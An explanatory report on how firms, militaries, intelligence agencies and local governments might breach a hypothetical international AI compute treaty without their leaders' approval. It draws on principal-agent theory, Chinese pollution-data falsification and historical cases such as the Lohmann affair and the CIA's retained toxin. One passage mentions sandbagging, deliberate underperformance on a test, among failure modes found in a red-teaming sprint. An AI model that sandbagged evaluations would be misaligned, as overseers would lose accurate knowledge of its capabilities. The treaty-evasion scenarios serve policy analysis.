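# Unauthorised violations of an AI treaty by firms and state agencies

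## What an AI treaty would limit, and why the cheater is usually pictured as a state

An AI treaty is an agreement between governments to limit the development of the most capable AI systems, often called frontier AI. Supporters worry about misuse, war, and people losing control of systems that outperform them at most mental work. As of December 2026, no binding AI treaty exists, but several researchers have drafted proposals, and others have worked on verification, the methods one government can use to check that another is complying.

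People who work on verification tend to picture the cheater as a state whose leaders decide to break the rules. But a company might train a model above the limit and tell nobody in government, or an intelligence agency might leave a room full of chips off the national register. A minister might learn of either and keep quiet. An *unauthorised violation* is a breach of a treaty limit, by a firm or state body, that the top political leadership did not order or approve. "Top leadership" means the head of government and the few ministers or party leaders who can commit the state.

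### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China, where most frontier AI is developed, have begun discussing AI risk but have not agreed on any limits. During Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in late September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. They are nearly identical, except that the White House writes "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese State Council writes "AI". Neither passage caps training, chips or research. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the US lead, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China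 should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A month later, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", but Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) gives no detail of what those rules would cover.

Both governments promised a further exchange in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said beforehand that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that the dialogue included no commitment to slow development. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military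 AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) pointed out that neither side has explained how that would work. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader understanding on AI safety without giving its content, and EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) found no new agreement on advanced technology. Coverage of the summit does not make clear whether the AI dialogue held its own session that month. The two leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

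The incident channel is the part most relevant to unauthorised violations, because a government that caught one of its own laboratories doing something dangerous could use it to warn the other side. But public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

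### What a draft agreement would restrict

There is no treaty text to examine, so this section uses a detailed proposal as its example. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a complete agreement, article by article. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI. They want to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead the coalition and initially make up its Executive Council, and a technical body would run the monitoring. They concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

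An AI treaty would mainly limit compute, the processing used to train or run an AI model. Training sets a model's internal parameters, and the computation it takes is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Chips are measured in units of the H100, a processor that Nvidia designed for AI work.

| What the draft limits | Level | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
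| Further training of an existing model | Above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Medium-sized training runs | Above 10^22 FLOP, up to the prohibited level | The state reports the run in advance; US and Chinese inspectors on site must approve it in writing |
| Clusters of AI chips | More than the equivalent of 16 H100s | The chips must sit in a declared facility, under monitoring |

The 10^24 FLOP threshold is strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had already passed the threshold.

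The chip limit supports the training limits by slowing large runs. A run's duration is its total FLOP divided by the combined useful speed of its chips. Scher and colleagues assume low-precision arithmetic and chips that are busy half the time, which gives roughly 10^15 useful operations per second per chip. At that speed, sixteen chips would reach the monitored band at 10^22 FLOP in about a week. They would need two years to reach the prohibited line at 10^24, so a developer who stays under the cluster limit could cross it only very slowly.

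With 160 H100s, ten times as many, the same training run would take about 73 days. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so 160 would have cost something like $5 million, a sum that a company division or a military research office can spend without asking a head of government. A run of that size would still have fallen short of the 2025 frontier, but it would become more useful to a violator over time, because the FLOP needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling about threefold each year.

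That trend is also why the draft restricts some research. If methods keep improving, a fixed FLOP limit permits stronger models every year. The restricted fields include better ways of training general-purpose models, ways of spreading training across many unmonitored sites, and improvements in making or designing AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, is still allowed. Research is much harder to monitor than chips. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000 and think a determined intelligence service would notice a large hidden effort. They are less confident that it would notice a handful of researchers developing a different approach to AI on ordinary hardware.

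### Who signs and who holds the chips

Governments would sign this agreement, but companies own most of the relevant data centres and employ most of the relevant people. The draft restricts those companies through their governments. Each state agrees not to conduct training runs above the thresholds and "not to permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to do so. A government can break the second promise through weakness or inattention as well as bad faith. The legal rules of attribution, which decide when a body's conduct counts as the state's own, determine whether a run by a rogue military unit would break the first promise or only the second.

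To keep the second promise, a state needs laws, licences, inspections and penalties that apply the treaty to people and companies. Lawyers call this national implementation. Under the draft, states would have 120 days to find every cluster above the limit and bring it into a declared facility. They could search sales records, interview the technicians who build data centres and require owners to report their chips. Each state would also have a domestic agency keep in touch with researchers near the restricted fields and punish those who cross into them. The draft would also protect insiders who report violations. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain in private hands, but they would be monitored. One precedent is the law the United States passed in 1998 to bring its firms into line with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons.

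Jurisdictions can also overlap. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country whose employee in a second country operates chips in a third. Under their text, each of the three states is responsible for stopping the part within its jurisdiction.

Militaries and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centres, some of which exceed the computing power of 16 H100s for reasons unrelated to AI. The draft therefore lets sensitive sites substitute automated checks for some of the visits by foreign inspectors. Without this concession, a major power may well refuse to sign. But it would also leave the least foreign oversight over organisations that already keep secrets as part of their work, sometimes from other parts of their own government.

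One clause covers violations that a government did not know about. It requires a state that discovers a run above the thresholds to report it to the technical body and halt it. Elsewhere, the group again pictures the cheater as a state. Its examples of who might defeat the agreement are countries outside it and covert state-backed projects inside it, and its chief worry about hidden chips is that a country will deliberately undermine its own effort to find them.

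### The single-actor assumption

This view rests on a *single-actor assumption*, that a state decides as one body whether to comply or cheat. Scher and Thiergart (2024) make it explicitly in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They survey methods the United States and China could use to verify each other's compliance with a bilateral deal: locating AI chips, confirming that known chips are not running a large training job, and checking that the results of a model's safety tests are genuine. They expect major future AI projects to involve the state, and they take the main threat to be "sophisticated and well-resourced nation-state actors". Such a state controls the chips and may spend billions of dollars on AI and billions more on deceiving inspectors. They therefore want measures that make cheating much harder, for instance by making a prohibited run take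 more than a hundred times as long. They treat companies mainly as a matter for domestic regulation, which they set aside, though they note that many of the same tools would work there.

There are good reasons to picture the cheater as a state. A tamper-proof seal that defeats a state's best engineers ought to defeat a company's, so designing for the strongest opponent covers many weaker ones. Distrust between governments is also harder to resolve, because a government can send the police to a firm it suspects on its own soil, but a foreign government cannot. Scher and Thiergart argue that the gains from stronger AI go mostly to whoever builds it while the catastrophic risks fall on everyone, so a state might decide that cheating is in its interest even if it would rather everyone held back. Finally, if governments take over frontier development, a firm's decision and a state's decision start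 to become the same. This last reason is the weakest, because a year after Scher and Thiergart's survey, Scher's later group judged that under current conditions a private company would probably be the one to build superintelligence, perhaps in partnership with government agencies.

The argument from the strongest opponent works well for seals and sensors, but less well for steps that depend on what a government knows. In the survey's low-tech plan, countries declare their data centres and count the chips inside, and inspectors check a random sample. If an agency has deceived its own government, that government will submit a false declaration in good faith. The inspectors may still find the missing chips, but they would be wrong to conclude that the leadership lied. They might also miss out on the government's help, since a government that wants to comply can search its own agencies far more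 thoroughly than any foreigner can.

Scher and Thiergart do not claim to have covered this, and they list domestic regulation and less capable adversaries among the priorities for future work. Their survey and the draft agreement share an author and an institute, so together they are evidence of how one group frames the problem but only weak evidence about the field as a whole.

### How deeply leaders can be involved

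Dropping the single-actor assumption leaves more than two possibilities. Leaders' involvement in a breach can take five forms.

| Step | Position of the top leadership | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered | They instruct a body to exceed the limit | A head of government tells a state laboratory to train above 10^24 FLOP |
| Tacitly approved | They give no order but let it be understood that they want the result | A minister demands a stronger model by spring, knowing that no lawful run could produce it |
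| Tolerated | They know, or choose not to find out, and do not stop it | A minister reads a report about an undeclared cluster and files it away |
| Unknown | They do not know, and have given the body no specific instruction | An agency decides for itself that the limit does not cover its classified data centre |
| Forbidden | They have told the body to keep the limit, and it breaks the limit anyway | A company hides a run from the national regulator |

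Tolerated, unknown and forbidden breaches are unauthorised violations. Under tacit approval, unlike toleration, the leaders wanted the breach before it began. Leaders will often be unaware of forbidden breaches too, so whether a breach is classed as unknown or forbidden depends on what they had told the body to do. Where a state has written the treaty into its criminal law, most breaches by companies would start out as forbidden. Knowledge can also be split within the leadership, as when a defence minister knows of a breach and the head of government does not.

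The word "sanction" can mean either to permit or to punish, so a "sanctioned violation" could be one that leaders allowed or one that other countries penalised. The draft agreement uses "sanctions" to mean penalties, and the rest of this report uses the word only in that sense. It uses "approval" for consent from leaders.

A breach can move along the scale while it is under way. Suppose a state laboratory secretly starts a run on 160 H100s, and a minister hears of it on day 30. Under the draft, the government must now report the run and halt it. If it does, the breach remains an unauthorised violation that the state dealt with. If the minister lets the run finish on day 73 to see what comes out, the government has tolerated it. If the government also protects the laboratory from inspection, prosecution or exposure, it is *shielding* the violation. That would be fairly easy for the two leading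 powers, because both sit on the Executive Council, and a challenge inspection (a short-notice visit to a suspected site) needs every member's agreement. If the leaders then take over the finished model and make the project state policy, they have *adopted* the violation. Everything the laboratory does from then on is ordered, even though the leaders did not order the original run.

A programme that a government authorised can also become an unauthorised one. A government might fund a large training programme and then cancel it after signing the treaty, but the laboratory might carry on with the same staff and machines.

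Under the draft, a government that receives a complaint from another party must acknowledge it within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. If the violation was unauthorised, the government's leaders may have only those five days to find out what one of their own agencies has done.

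## Why a subordinate breaks a limit its government has accepted

A head of government signs an AI treaty, but most of the people who must comply with it work in company data centres, military research offices and provincial governments. Economists call this a principal-agent relationship. The principal (here the top leadership) assigns a task to an agent that has its own interests and knowledge. The classic example is an employer who cannot tell whether an employee is working.

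Feaver (2003), in *Armed servants*, applied the idea to the US armed forces and the civilians who command them. In his account, soldiers decide whether to obey by judging whether civilians will catch misbehaviour and then punish it. Feaver calls obedience "working" and its opposite "shirking". *Agency Theory*, an article that explains Feaver's model and considers how well it fits African states, points out that an army can pursue a goal vigorously and still be shirking if the civilians wanted something else. A laboratory whose staff work through the night to finish a prohibited training run is shirking in this sense.

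### Different goals and hidden information

A loyal subordinate can still want something different from its government. Feaver assumes that officers care about their honour, about policies that win battles without wasting their lives, and about running their own affairs. The last two concerns could turn a military against an AI limit. If officers expect a rival to field stronger AI, they may see the limit as a decision to lose soldiers. Feaver holds that civilians in a democracy still "have the right to be wrong".

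Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, objected to treating a government as one rational decision-maker and offered two alternatives. In the first, a state's actions are the output of large organisations following their own routines. These organisations judge their health by staff and budget, resist tasks that conflict with their existing goals, and continue programmes after the costs exceed the benefits. Such habits could keep a cancelled training programme running even if nobody at the laboratory meant to defy the government.

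Allison's second alternative is bureaucratic politics, in which policy results from bargaining among officials who hold different jobs and see different sides of a problem. A defence minister who argued against the treaty and lost still runs a ministry bound by it.

One of Allison's examples comes from arms control. In the 1960s the Soviet Union was building defences against ballistic missiles while seeking better relations with the United States, and Americans struggled to find one purpose that explained both. Allison thought the missile defences were largely the work of one organisation, the PVO, which had the budget and the habit of building such systems. Soviet leaders would have to interfere with the PVO for talks on limiting the defences to succeed. The two countries agreed limits in 1972, so leaders can overcome this kind of resistance.

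Agents also tend to know more than their principals. A car owner relies on a mechanic to say which repairs are necessary, and the mechanic profits from the expensive ones. During the 1962 missile crisis, President Kennedy asked whether the Air Force could destroy the Soviet missiles in Cuba with a small, precise strike. The Air Force would not guarantee more than 90% success. Its planners had dismissed such a strike without studying it in detail, saying the missiles were "mobile". The following week, civilian experts worked out that moving one took six days. A head of government who asks whether a cluster of chips is training a new model or only running an old one may similarly depend on the laboratory operating the cluster for the answer.

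Later scholars have criticised Allison's theory. *Rethinking Allison's Models* (Bendor and Hammond, 1992) examined its internal logic and concluded that all three models, including the rational one he was criticising, needed substantial reformulation. Bernstein's *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* argued that the 1999 edition of Allison's book on the crisis still failed to explain it. The evidence for one of the most relevant stories is also among the weakest. Published accounts held that Kennedy overruled the Navy and had its blockade line moved closer to Cuba. Allison inferred from the position of one boarded freighter that the Navy had never moved the line, but he called his reconstruction somewhat speculative. His work is more useful for deciding what to look for inside a government than for predicting which agency will disobey.

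### Watching and punishing

Leaders can monitor their agents through what Feaver calls "fire alarms", outsiders such as journalists, think tanks or a rival service who have their own reasons to notice and report misconduct. They can also use more intrusive "police patrols", which are audits, inspections and compulsory reports that they carry out or order. The more burdensome monitoring is for leaders, the less intrusive it is likely to be, according to the Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld*, which summarises Feaver's argument. That would push a busy government towards fire alarms, which work worst in secret programmes because few people know about the work and those who talk about it may go to prison.

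Better technology makes it easier to monitor agents, but they may respond by resisting in other ways. Coletta and Feaver (2006), in *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age*, argue that as officers lose autonomy, they engage in more tacit bargaining with the president over the resources committed to a crisis. By analogy, an agency that knew it could not hide its chips might fight for an exemption before the treaty was signed.

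A principal may catch a disobedient agent and still not punish it. Earlier principal-agent theorists mostly assumed that punishment was automatic, and Feaver's main addition was to drop that assumption. Armies have sometimes responded to attempted punishment with a coup. Even where a coup is unthinkable, dismissing a popular general is politically damaging. In *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, Bessner and Lorber (2012) compare two American cases in which they see little doubt that the general was insubordinate. Douglas MacArthur defied President Truman during the Korean War, and Truman dismissed him. Colin Powell blocked President Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly in the military and kept his post.

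Feaver confined his theory to countries where the armed forces accept that civilians may punish them. *Agency Theory* disputes this restriction, since civilians and the armed forces manoeuvre for advantage in weaker democracies too. Applying the theory to a one-party state such as China extends it further than either Feaver or *Agency Theory* did. Even in the United States, incentives may not be the whole explanation. *Principled Agents* (2017), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, adds the culture of each armed service to the theory, so two services could respond differently to the same rules and penalties.

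### When a violation pays

These pieces fit into a simple condition. An agent that weighs the odds will violate the limit when

G > p × s × F

G is what the agent gains from the violation, p is the chance that its government finds out, s is the chance that the government then punishes the agent, and F is the penalty. The right-hand side is the expected penalty. The numbers below are invented, with G = 100 and F = 500 throughout.

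| Situation | p | s | Expected penalty | Does the agent violate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.3 | 0.5 | 75 | Yes |
| Better detection | 0.5 | 0.5 | 125 | No |
| Firmer punishment | 0.3 | 0.8 | 120 | No |
| Certain detection, timid leaders | 1.0 | 0.1 | 50 | Yes |

In the last row, the government catches every violation and still deters nobody. Better monitoring cannot help there, because p is already at its maximum.

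The condition assumes that the agent keeps its gain after being caught. If leaders who punish a laboratory also delete the model it trained, the laboratory keeps G only when it escapes punishment. With s at 0.5, the government would then need to catch just over a third of violations to deter the laboratory, rather than just over 40%.

The agent acts on its own estimates of p and s, so a detection method does not deter agencies that have never heard of it. The penalty also has to reach whoever makes the decision. A fine on a state laboratory moves public money from one account to another, whereas dismissal would affect its director personally. Honour can reduce G, and for many officials the reduction may be large enough to prevent a violation. Scholars disagree about how much penalties matter to treaty compliance, compared with clear rules and practical help.

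### Companies, armed forces and intelligence agencies

For an AI company, G is mostly the commercial value of being ahead. American AI executives often say that China leaves them no choice but to race, but Thorbecke (2026) writes in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that the fiercest pressure seems to come from other American companies. A treaty could increase G, since a company that cheats while its rivals comply gains a lead they cannot legally match. But governments know how to prosecute companies, so s should be fairly high for an ordinary firm. It would be lower for a firm whose models the government itself relied on. Fines also deter less when a company is close to bankruptcy, because it cannot pay more than it has. The threat of prison for executives is not limited by the company's assets.

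A military unit gains a stronger weapon or a larger budget by breaking the limit, and its leaders may want the weapon too, which makes s low. A minister may find it awkward to punish officers for trying too hard to defend the country, especially while the rival power is under suspicion.

Intelligence agencies are the best placed of the three. They practise compartmentation, limiting knowledge of secret work to a few cleared people, even within one agency. Their overseers learn about much of this work from the agencies' own briefings, so p is low. The agencies are also hard to punish, because a public trial could expose the programme to the foreign governments they were hiding it from.

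### Local governments in China

Some agents are governments themselves. *A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group Control AI, proposes a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models and would have national regulators license the larger models that remain legal. In June 2025 Apart Research hosted a red-teaming sprint to look for ways the plan could fail. *Moratorium on the development of general AI systems* (Giftson T, 2025) pointed to states' weak incentives to join and to sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test).

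Another participant asked how the plan would work in China and focused partly on local officials, whose superiors reward them for growth, investment and prestige. In one hypothetical scenario, a frontier laboratory becomes a "regional champion" with close ties to the local government. Officials help shape its safety assessments, filter the information that reaches the central regulator and delay inspections. In another, a laboratory trains several models that each stay under the compute threshold, passes a basic audit and then merges them into a far more capable model. No Chinese laboratory or local government is known to have done what either scenario describes.

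The participant gave air pollution as a real example, and said that between 2013 and 2017 local governments in Hebei and Shandong protected their industries by under-reporting emissions, disabling monitors and delaying enforcement. They stopped, the participant said, only when Beijing sent inspection teams that bypassed them.

There is good evidence of false reporting in China. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* used 654 comparisons around the dates when monitoring became automatic. Reported levels of PM10, a measure of airborne particles, jumped by 35% and stayed up, presumably because earlier reports had understated the pollution. *Environmental Vertical Management Reform and Data Manipulation in the Public Sector* compares official figures with satellite data from 2014 onwards and finds that the official figures improved much more. Beijing evidently knew about the problem.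 The historian Daniel Gardner, quoted in *China Fraud Case Raises Smog Suspicions*, Radio Free Asia's report on a tampering case in Xi'an, noted that two revised pollution laws single out local officials who falsify data. But the central government depends on information from below and can check it only selectively, as Science Norway explains.

Inspection teams do not seem to have fully solved the problem. *Deterrent Effect of Central Environmental Supervision System* (Zhou, Feng and Chen, 2021) describes local governments taking fierce action during the month of an inspection, with only a temporary improvement in air quality. In the condition above, p rose while the inspectors were in town.

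Beijing also tried taking the monitoring stations away from city governments, and from 2016 had outside firms of its choosing run them. *Strategic capture* (2025) found that local governments then started buying more from the firms assigned to them. After these purchases, both reported pollution and enforcement against nearby polluters fell. The local governments seem to have bought off their monitors. A later version of the paper, *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, notes that Beijing has judged city leaders partly on environmental targets since 2005, and that these targets can conflict with the rewards for economic growth.

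Monitoring can still work. Axbard and Deng found in *Informed Enforcement* that real-time monitors increased enforcement against local firms and reduced pollution. The effects came from officials with performance incentives and were stronger where the data were hard to manipulate. This suggests that the people who maintain monitoring equipment for an AI treaty should not depend on the monitored site or its local government for business.

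Pollution is an imperfect guide to AI, though, because a country has only a few frontier laboratories compared with its many polluting factories, so central officials can give each laboratory far more attention. Bartley argues that Beijing is already asserting direct control over AI development and pressing local governments and firms to serve national security goals. If so, a mayor would have less room to protect an AI laboratory than a steel mill. The red-teaming participant also saw central control as a possible remedy, but one that offers no protection if the central leadership itself decides to cheat.

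### American equivalents

The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, has published the opposite worry, that Americans would mostly obey an AI treaty because the rule of law backs it, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that people in China did not. The claim about China concerns cheating that leaders approve. The claim about the United States is partly right. Independent courts and a free press should raise both p and s for American companies, but they do much less for classified programmes, and Feaver developed his theory, which presumes that agents may shirk, from American cases.

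A US state governor who had attracted a large data centre with tax breaks, or a member of Congress whose district depended on it, would have some of the same motives as a Chinese mayor. They would most likely put political pressure on the federal regulator, because federal inspectors could count the chips themselves rather than rely on state officials' figures. The nearest American match for a regional champion may be a laboratory with a powerful federal customer. A defence or intelligence agency that relied on the laboratory's models could vouch for it, or classify the work so that ordinary inspectors never saw it. This is conjecture, like the Chinese scenarios.

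### How small risks add up

Even if each agent is very likely to comply, a large country has many of them. Suppose that 20 bodies could each carry out a prohibited run, and that each has a 3% chance of doing so in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 comply is 0.97^20, or about 54%. The chance of at least one violation is therefore

1 − 0.97^20 ≈ 46%

Over five years it rises to about 95%. Cutting each body's yearly risk to 1% would bring the one-year figure down to 18%.

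Real agencies and companies would tend to break limits at the same times, because they share a government and read the same news. Suppose that nine years in ten are calm, with a 1% risk of violation for each body, and one year in ten is tense, with a 21% risk. The tension might come from a rumour that the other side is cheating. The average risk is still 3%, but the chance of at least one violation in a year drops from 46% to about 26%. About four violations would be expected in a tense year, when the other party was most suspicious and could mistake them for government policy.

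Correlation also means that when a government catches one violator, it should raise its estimate of the risk that others are violating. In the example with calm and tense years, finding one violator makes a tense year much more likely, and the estimated risk for each of the other 19 bodies rises from 3% to 15%, whereas it would stay at 3% if the bodies were independent. A government that has just caught one laboratory would therefore have good reason to search the rest.

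The correlation can also be negative, for instance if one exposed violation scares everyone else into complying. Violations would then be spread more evenly across the years, and the chance of at least one in a given year could exceed 46%, up to a maximum of 60% (20 times 3%).

### Promises that leaders cannot keep

A government can sign a treaty sincerely and still breach it. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) distinguishes two ways of breaking an international agreement. In voluntary defection, leaders could keep their promise but decide that they would benefit from breaking it. In involuntary defection, they cannot keep it because somebody at home has not gone along with the deal.

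Putnam uses "ratification" for any decision at home, formal or informal, that a deal needs before it can take effect. A parliament may have to vote, but bureaucratic agencies and interest groups can also withhold their cooperation. If a government agrees to an austerity programme with the International Monetary Fund and the labour unions refuse to cooperate, ratification has failed. An intelligence agency that keeps its chips off the national register has refused to ratify the treaty in the same sense.

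Breaches that a state's leaders don't know about or have forbidden are involuntary defections on their part. A breach they tolerate can start out that way, but it becomes voluntary once they know about it and could stop it.

Putnam adds that involuntary defection depends on uncertainty. Leaders who knew exactly what their agencies would accept would not propose a deal the agencies would reject. A government can reduce the risk by consulting its military and intelligence services before it signs, though this gives them a chance to demand exemptions. The other side will also want to know what the agencies will accept. At the Bonn economic summit of 1978, the negotiators worried much more about whether President Carter could deliver his energy promises at home than about whether he would try to cheat. The Americans worked hard to persuade the others that he could deliver, and he eventually did.

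A dishonest government can also use the distinction as an excuse. Putnam warns that outsiders may struggle to tell the two kinds of defection apart, and that a leader may present a voluntary breach as an involuntary one. The more often laboratories and agencies do act on their own, the more believable that excuse becomes.

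## Agencies and laboratories that acted behind their government's back

Government officials and scientists have acted on their own in this way before. In the 1920s a German naval captain paid for work on submarines and aircraft that a peace treaty had banned. In 1970 chemists at the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) kept a poison that President Nixon had told agencies to destroy. In 2000 scientists at a South Korean state institute enriched uranium without reporting it. The American leadership seems to have been unaware, but the German government knew a good deal, and it is still unclear how much the South Korean government knew.

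### Captain Lohmann's secret fund

The Treaty of Versailles, imposed on Germany after the First World War, barred it from having submarines or an air force. Between 1923 and 1927 Captain Walter Lohmann, who ran the German navy's transport division, secretly paid for work on both. *The Lohmann Affair*, a CIA study released in 1993, reconstructs the story from captured naval files and German cabinet records.

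Lohmann was a logistics officer whom the navy's commander, Admiral Paul Behnke, trusted completely. In early 1923 Lohmann took charge of the navy's "black" funds, which paid for rearmament. At least $25 million came from selling warships and submarines that the Allies had ordered Germany to scrap. Another $2.5 million was the navy's share of money that parliament had voted during the French occupation of the Ruhr, and about $2.25 million came from other sources. A single inspector, whom Lohmann chose, audited the accounts. The inspector could catch sloppy bookkeeping but had no authority to question what the money was for.

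With these funds Lohmann subsidised a submarine design bureau that three German shipyards ran in the Netherlands, and in 1926 he helped arrange for a Spanish yard at Cadiz to build one of the bureau's designs. He supported the aircraft makers Heinkel, Dornier and Rohrbach, and bought another aircraft company to test "commercial" planes that closely resembled foreign fighters and bombers. He also paid a flying service that taught a dozen young naval officers a year to fly.

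Lohmann's superiors agreed to most of these projects at the outset, and many required close cooperation with the naval staff. But he started and funded some on his own initiative, without telling even the navy's commander. Because the work was illegal under the treaty, everyone involved accepted that few people should know about it, which made it easy for Lohmann to keep things from his superiors too. Behnke and the defence minister, Otto Gessler, seem to have let him act as he saw fit. Gessler may not have known about every project, but he at least tolerated them by handing over a secret fund without asking how it was spent.

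By about 1926 the money was running low, and Lohmann tried to replace it with business profits. He backed a company that hoped to raise sunken ships by encasing them in ice, another that tried to make motor fuel from potatoes, and a third that sold bacon to the British. He also put more than $2.5 million into Phoebus, a film company with a capital of about $1 million, and told his superiors about only one of the five payments. That one was a loan guarantee. To get their signatures, he assured them that another firm would cover any loss, though he had secretly promised the firm's representative that it would not have to pay. He later signed two more guarantees himself, in the name of the German state.

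Kurd Wenkel, a financial writer at the *Berliner Tageblatt*, exposed him in a story published on 8 and 9 August 1927. Wenkel had noticed that Phoebus seemed to have official backing, and a former director with a grudge told him more. He was a fire alarm in Feaver's terms, but he thought the navy was using the film company to strengthen the German right and apparently knew nothing of the rearmament.

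The cabinet of Chancellor Wilhelm Marx tried to keep the treaty violations secret. It suspended Lohmann, opened an inquiry and pressed Wenkel's newspaper to silence Wenkel. Marx himself spoke to party leaders to make sure they stayed quiet. Gessler and the navy's new commander, Admiral Zenker, resigned. Lohmann had to retire on a reduced pension but faced no court-martial, partly because investigators found that he had not taken money for himself and partly because a trial might have revealed the violations. In parliament one Communist deputy, Ernst Schneller, correctly linked Lohmann to submarine construction in Spain. He also claimed that Germany's former enemies were helping it prepare an attack on the Soviet Union, and the mainstream press ignored him.

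Foreign newspapers missed the treaty violation. The CIA study found no record in the German Foreign Office files of any conversation about it with the British or French embassies, and concludes that London and Paris probably chose to ignore it. This is inferred from the lack of records, as the study was written without access to the British and French diplomatic reports.

The cabinet then took over the secret programme instead of ending it. It set up a "Supervisory Commission for the Secret Tasks of the Armed Forces", made up of the heads of the army and navy, the finance minister and the president of the national audit office. The commission had to approve every clandestine project. A regular budget officer, who could not start projects of his own, managed the navy's secret money. These controls were sensible, and the study found no further abuse of secrecy. They protected the government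 from its own officers, but they did not protect other countries from Germany, whose illegal spending rose from $1.7 million in 1928 to $5.25 million in 1933.

Hitler took power in January 1933, so the last of these figures belongs mostly to a different regime. The study also describes the later work as considerably larger than Lohmann's, which is hard to reconcile with its own numbers. Nearly $30 million passed through his fund in less than five years, or more than $6 million a year. The claim can be right only if much of that money was spent on films, bacon and other things the treaty allowed.

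The navy later divided the story in much the same way. In November 1945, prosecutors at the Nuremberg trial read out the outline of a secret naval history drawn up under the Nazis. It describes the work up to the Lohmann case as done "behind the back of the Reich Government" and parliament. From 1928 until the Nazis came to power, the work had the government's "tacit approval" but still bypassed parliament. After that, the government directed it. The outline's description of the first period goes too far, given what Gessler knew, and officers writing under Hitler had reason to boast of having defied the old republic. "Tacit" seems too weak for the second period, when a finance minister sat on the commission that approved the projects.

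### The poison in the CIA's vault

From 1952 the CIA paid the US Army's biological laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, to develop poisons and ways of delivering them. One of the poisons was a shellfish toxin, which the CIA first wanted as a faster suicide pill for its agents. Francis Gary Powers carried some, hidden in a silver dollar, when the Soviet Union shot down his spy plane in 1960. In 1975 the CIA found about 11 grams of the toxin in one of its own buildings, five years after Nixon ordered such stocks destroyed.

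A Senate committee under Frank Church investigated and published the testimony in *Unauthorized Storage of Toxic Agents* (1976). Edward Schantz, who had spent years purifying the toxin at Fort Detrick, told the committee in September 1975 that 11 grams was about a third of all that anyone had ever made. He estimated that that amount could kill 55,000 people if injected.

Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969 and extended the policy to toxins on 14 February 1970, allowing only what defensive research required. Both announcements were public, but the written order that followed on 20 February was classified secret. Its addressees included Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, who said he would have passed it to Thomas Karamessines, his deputy for covert operations, but doubted it went any further. Nathan Gordon, the head of the CIA's chemistry branch, was in charge of the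 toxin but never saw the order and relied on the public announcements. Schantz, at Fort Detrick, however, had seen essentially the same wording as the order.

Only two or three CIA officers at a time had clearance for the agency's biological weapons work at Fort Detrick, and they wrote little down. While Nixon's staff were studying whether to give up biological weapons, Richard Helms, the CIA's director, did not tell them that the agency had any, as far as he could recall. He said that the agency would not normally have revealed a secret activity to such a group. James Leonard, who negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention for the United States, said it had not occurred to his colleagues that the CIA might be involved, so they drafted the ban without knowing that it would cover a CIA stockpile.

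Gordon told the Church Committee how the toxin reached Washington. He had drafted a memo suggesting that the CIA move its stock to a private laboratory. His division chief, Sidney Gottlieb, rejected the idea and decided to end the project. Gordon went to Fort Detrick and told the Army that it could do what it liked with the CIA's holdings. Some days later, as he remembered it, an Army project officer called and offered to return the shellfish toxin before the Army listed it for destruction. Gordon talked it over with his own project officer and a technical consultant, and the three of them accepted without telling anyone above them.

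He was expecting 5 grams. The containers held more than twice that, and the rest had apparently belonged to the Army unit, so staff at Fort Detrick seem to have evaded the order too. Two inventories written there on 17 and 18 February 1970 listed very different amounts. Schantz had asked the unit for any leftover toxin to use in public health work. It gave him 100 milligrams, less than a hundredth of what went to the CIA, and he assumed that was everything. According to the Church Committee's record, Church later asked a Defense Department witness why no inventory from the time of Nixon's order listed the 11 grams.

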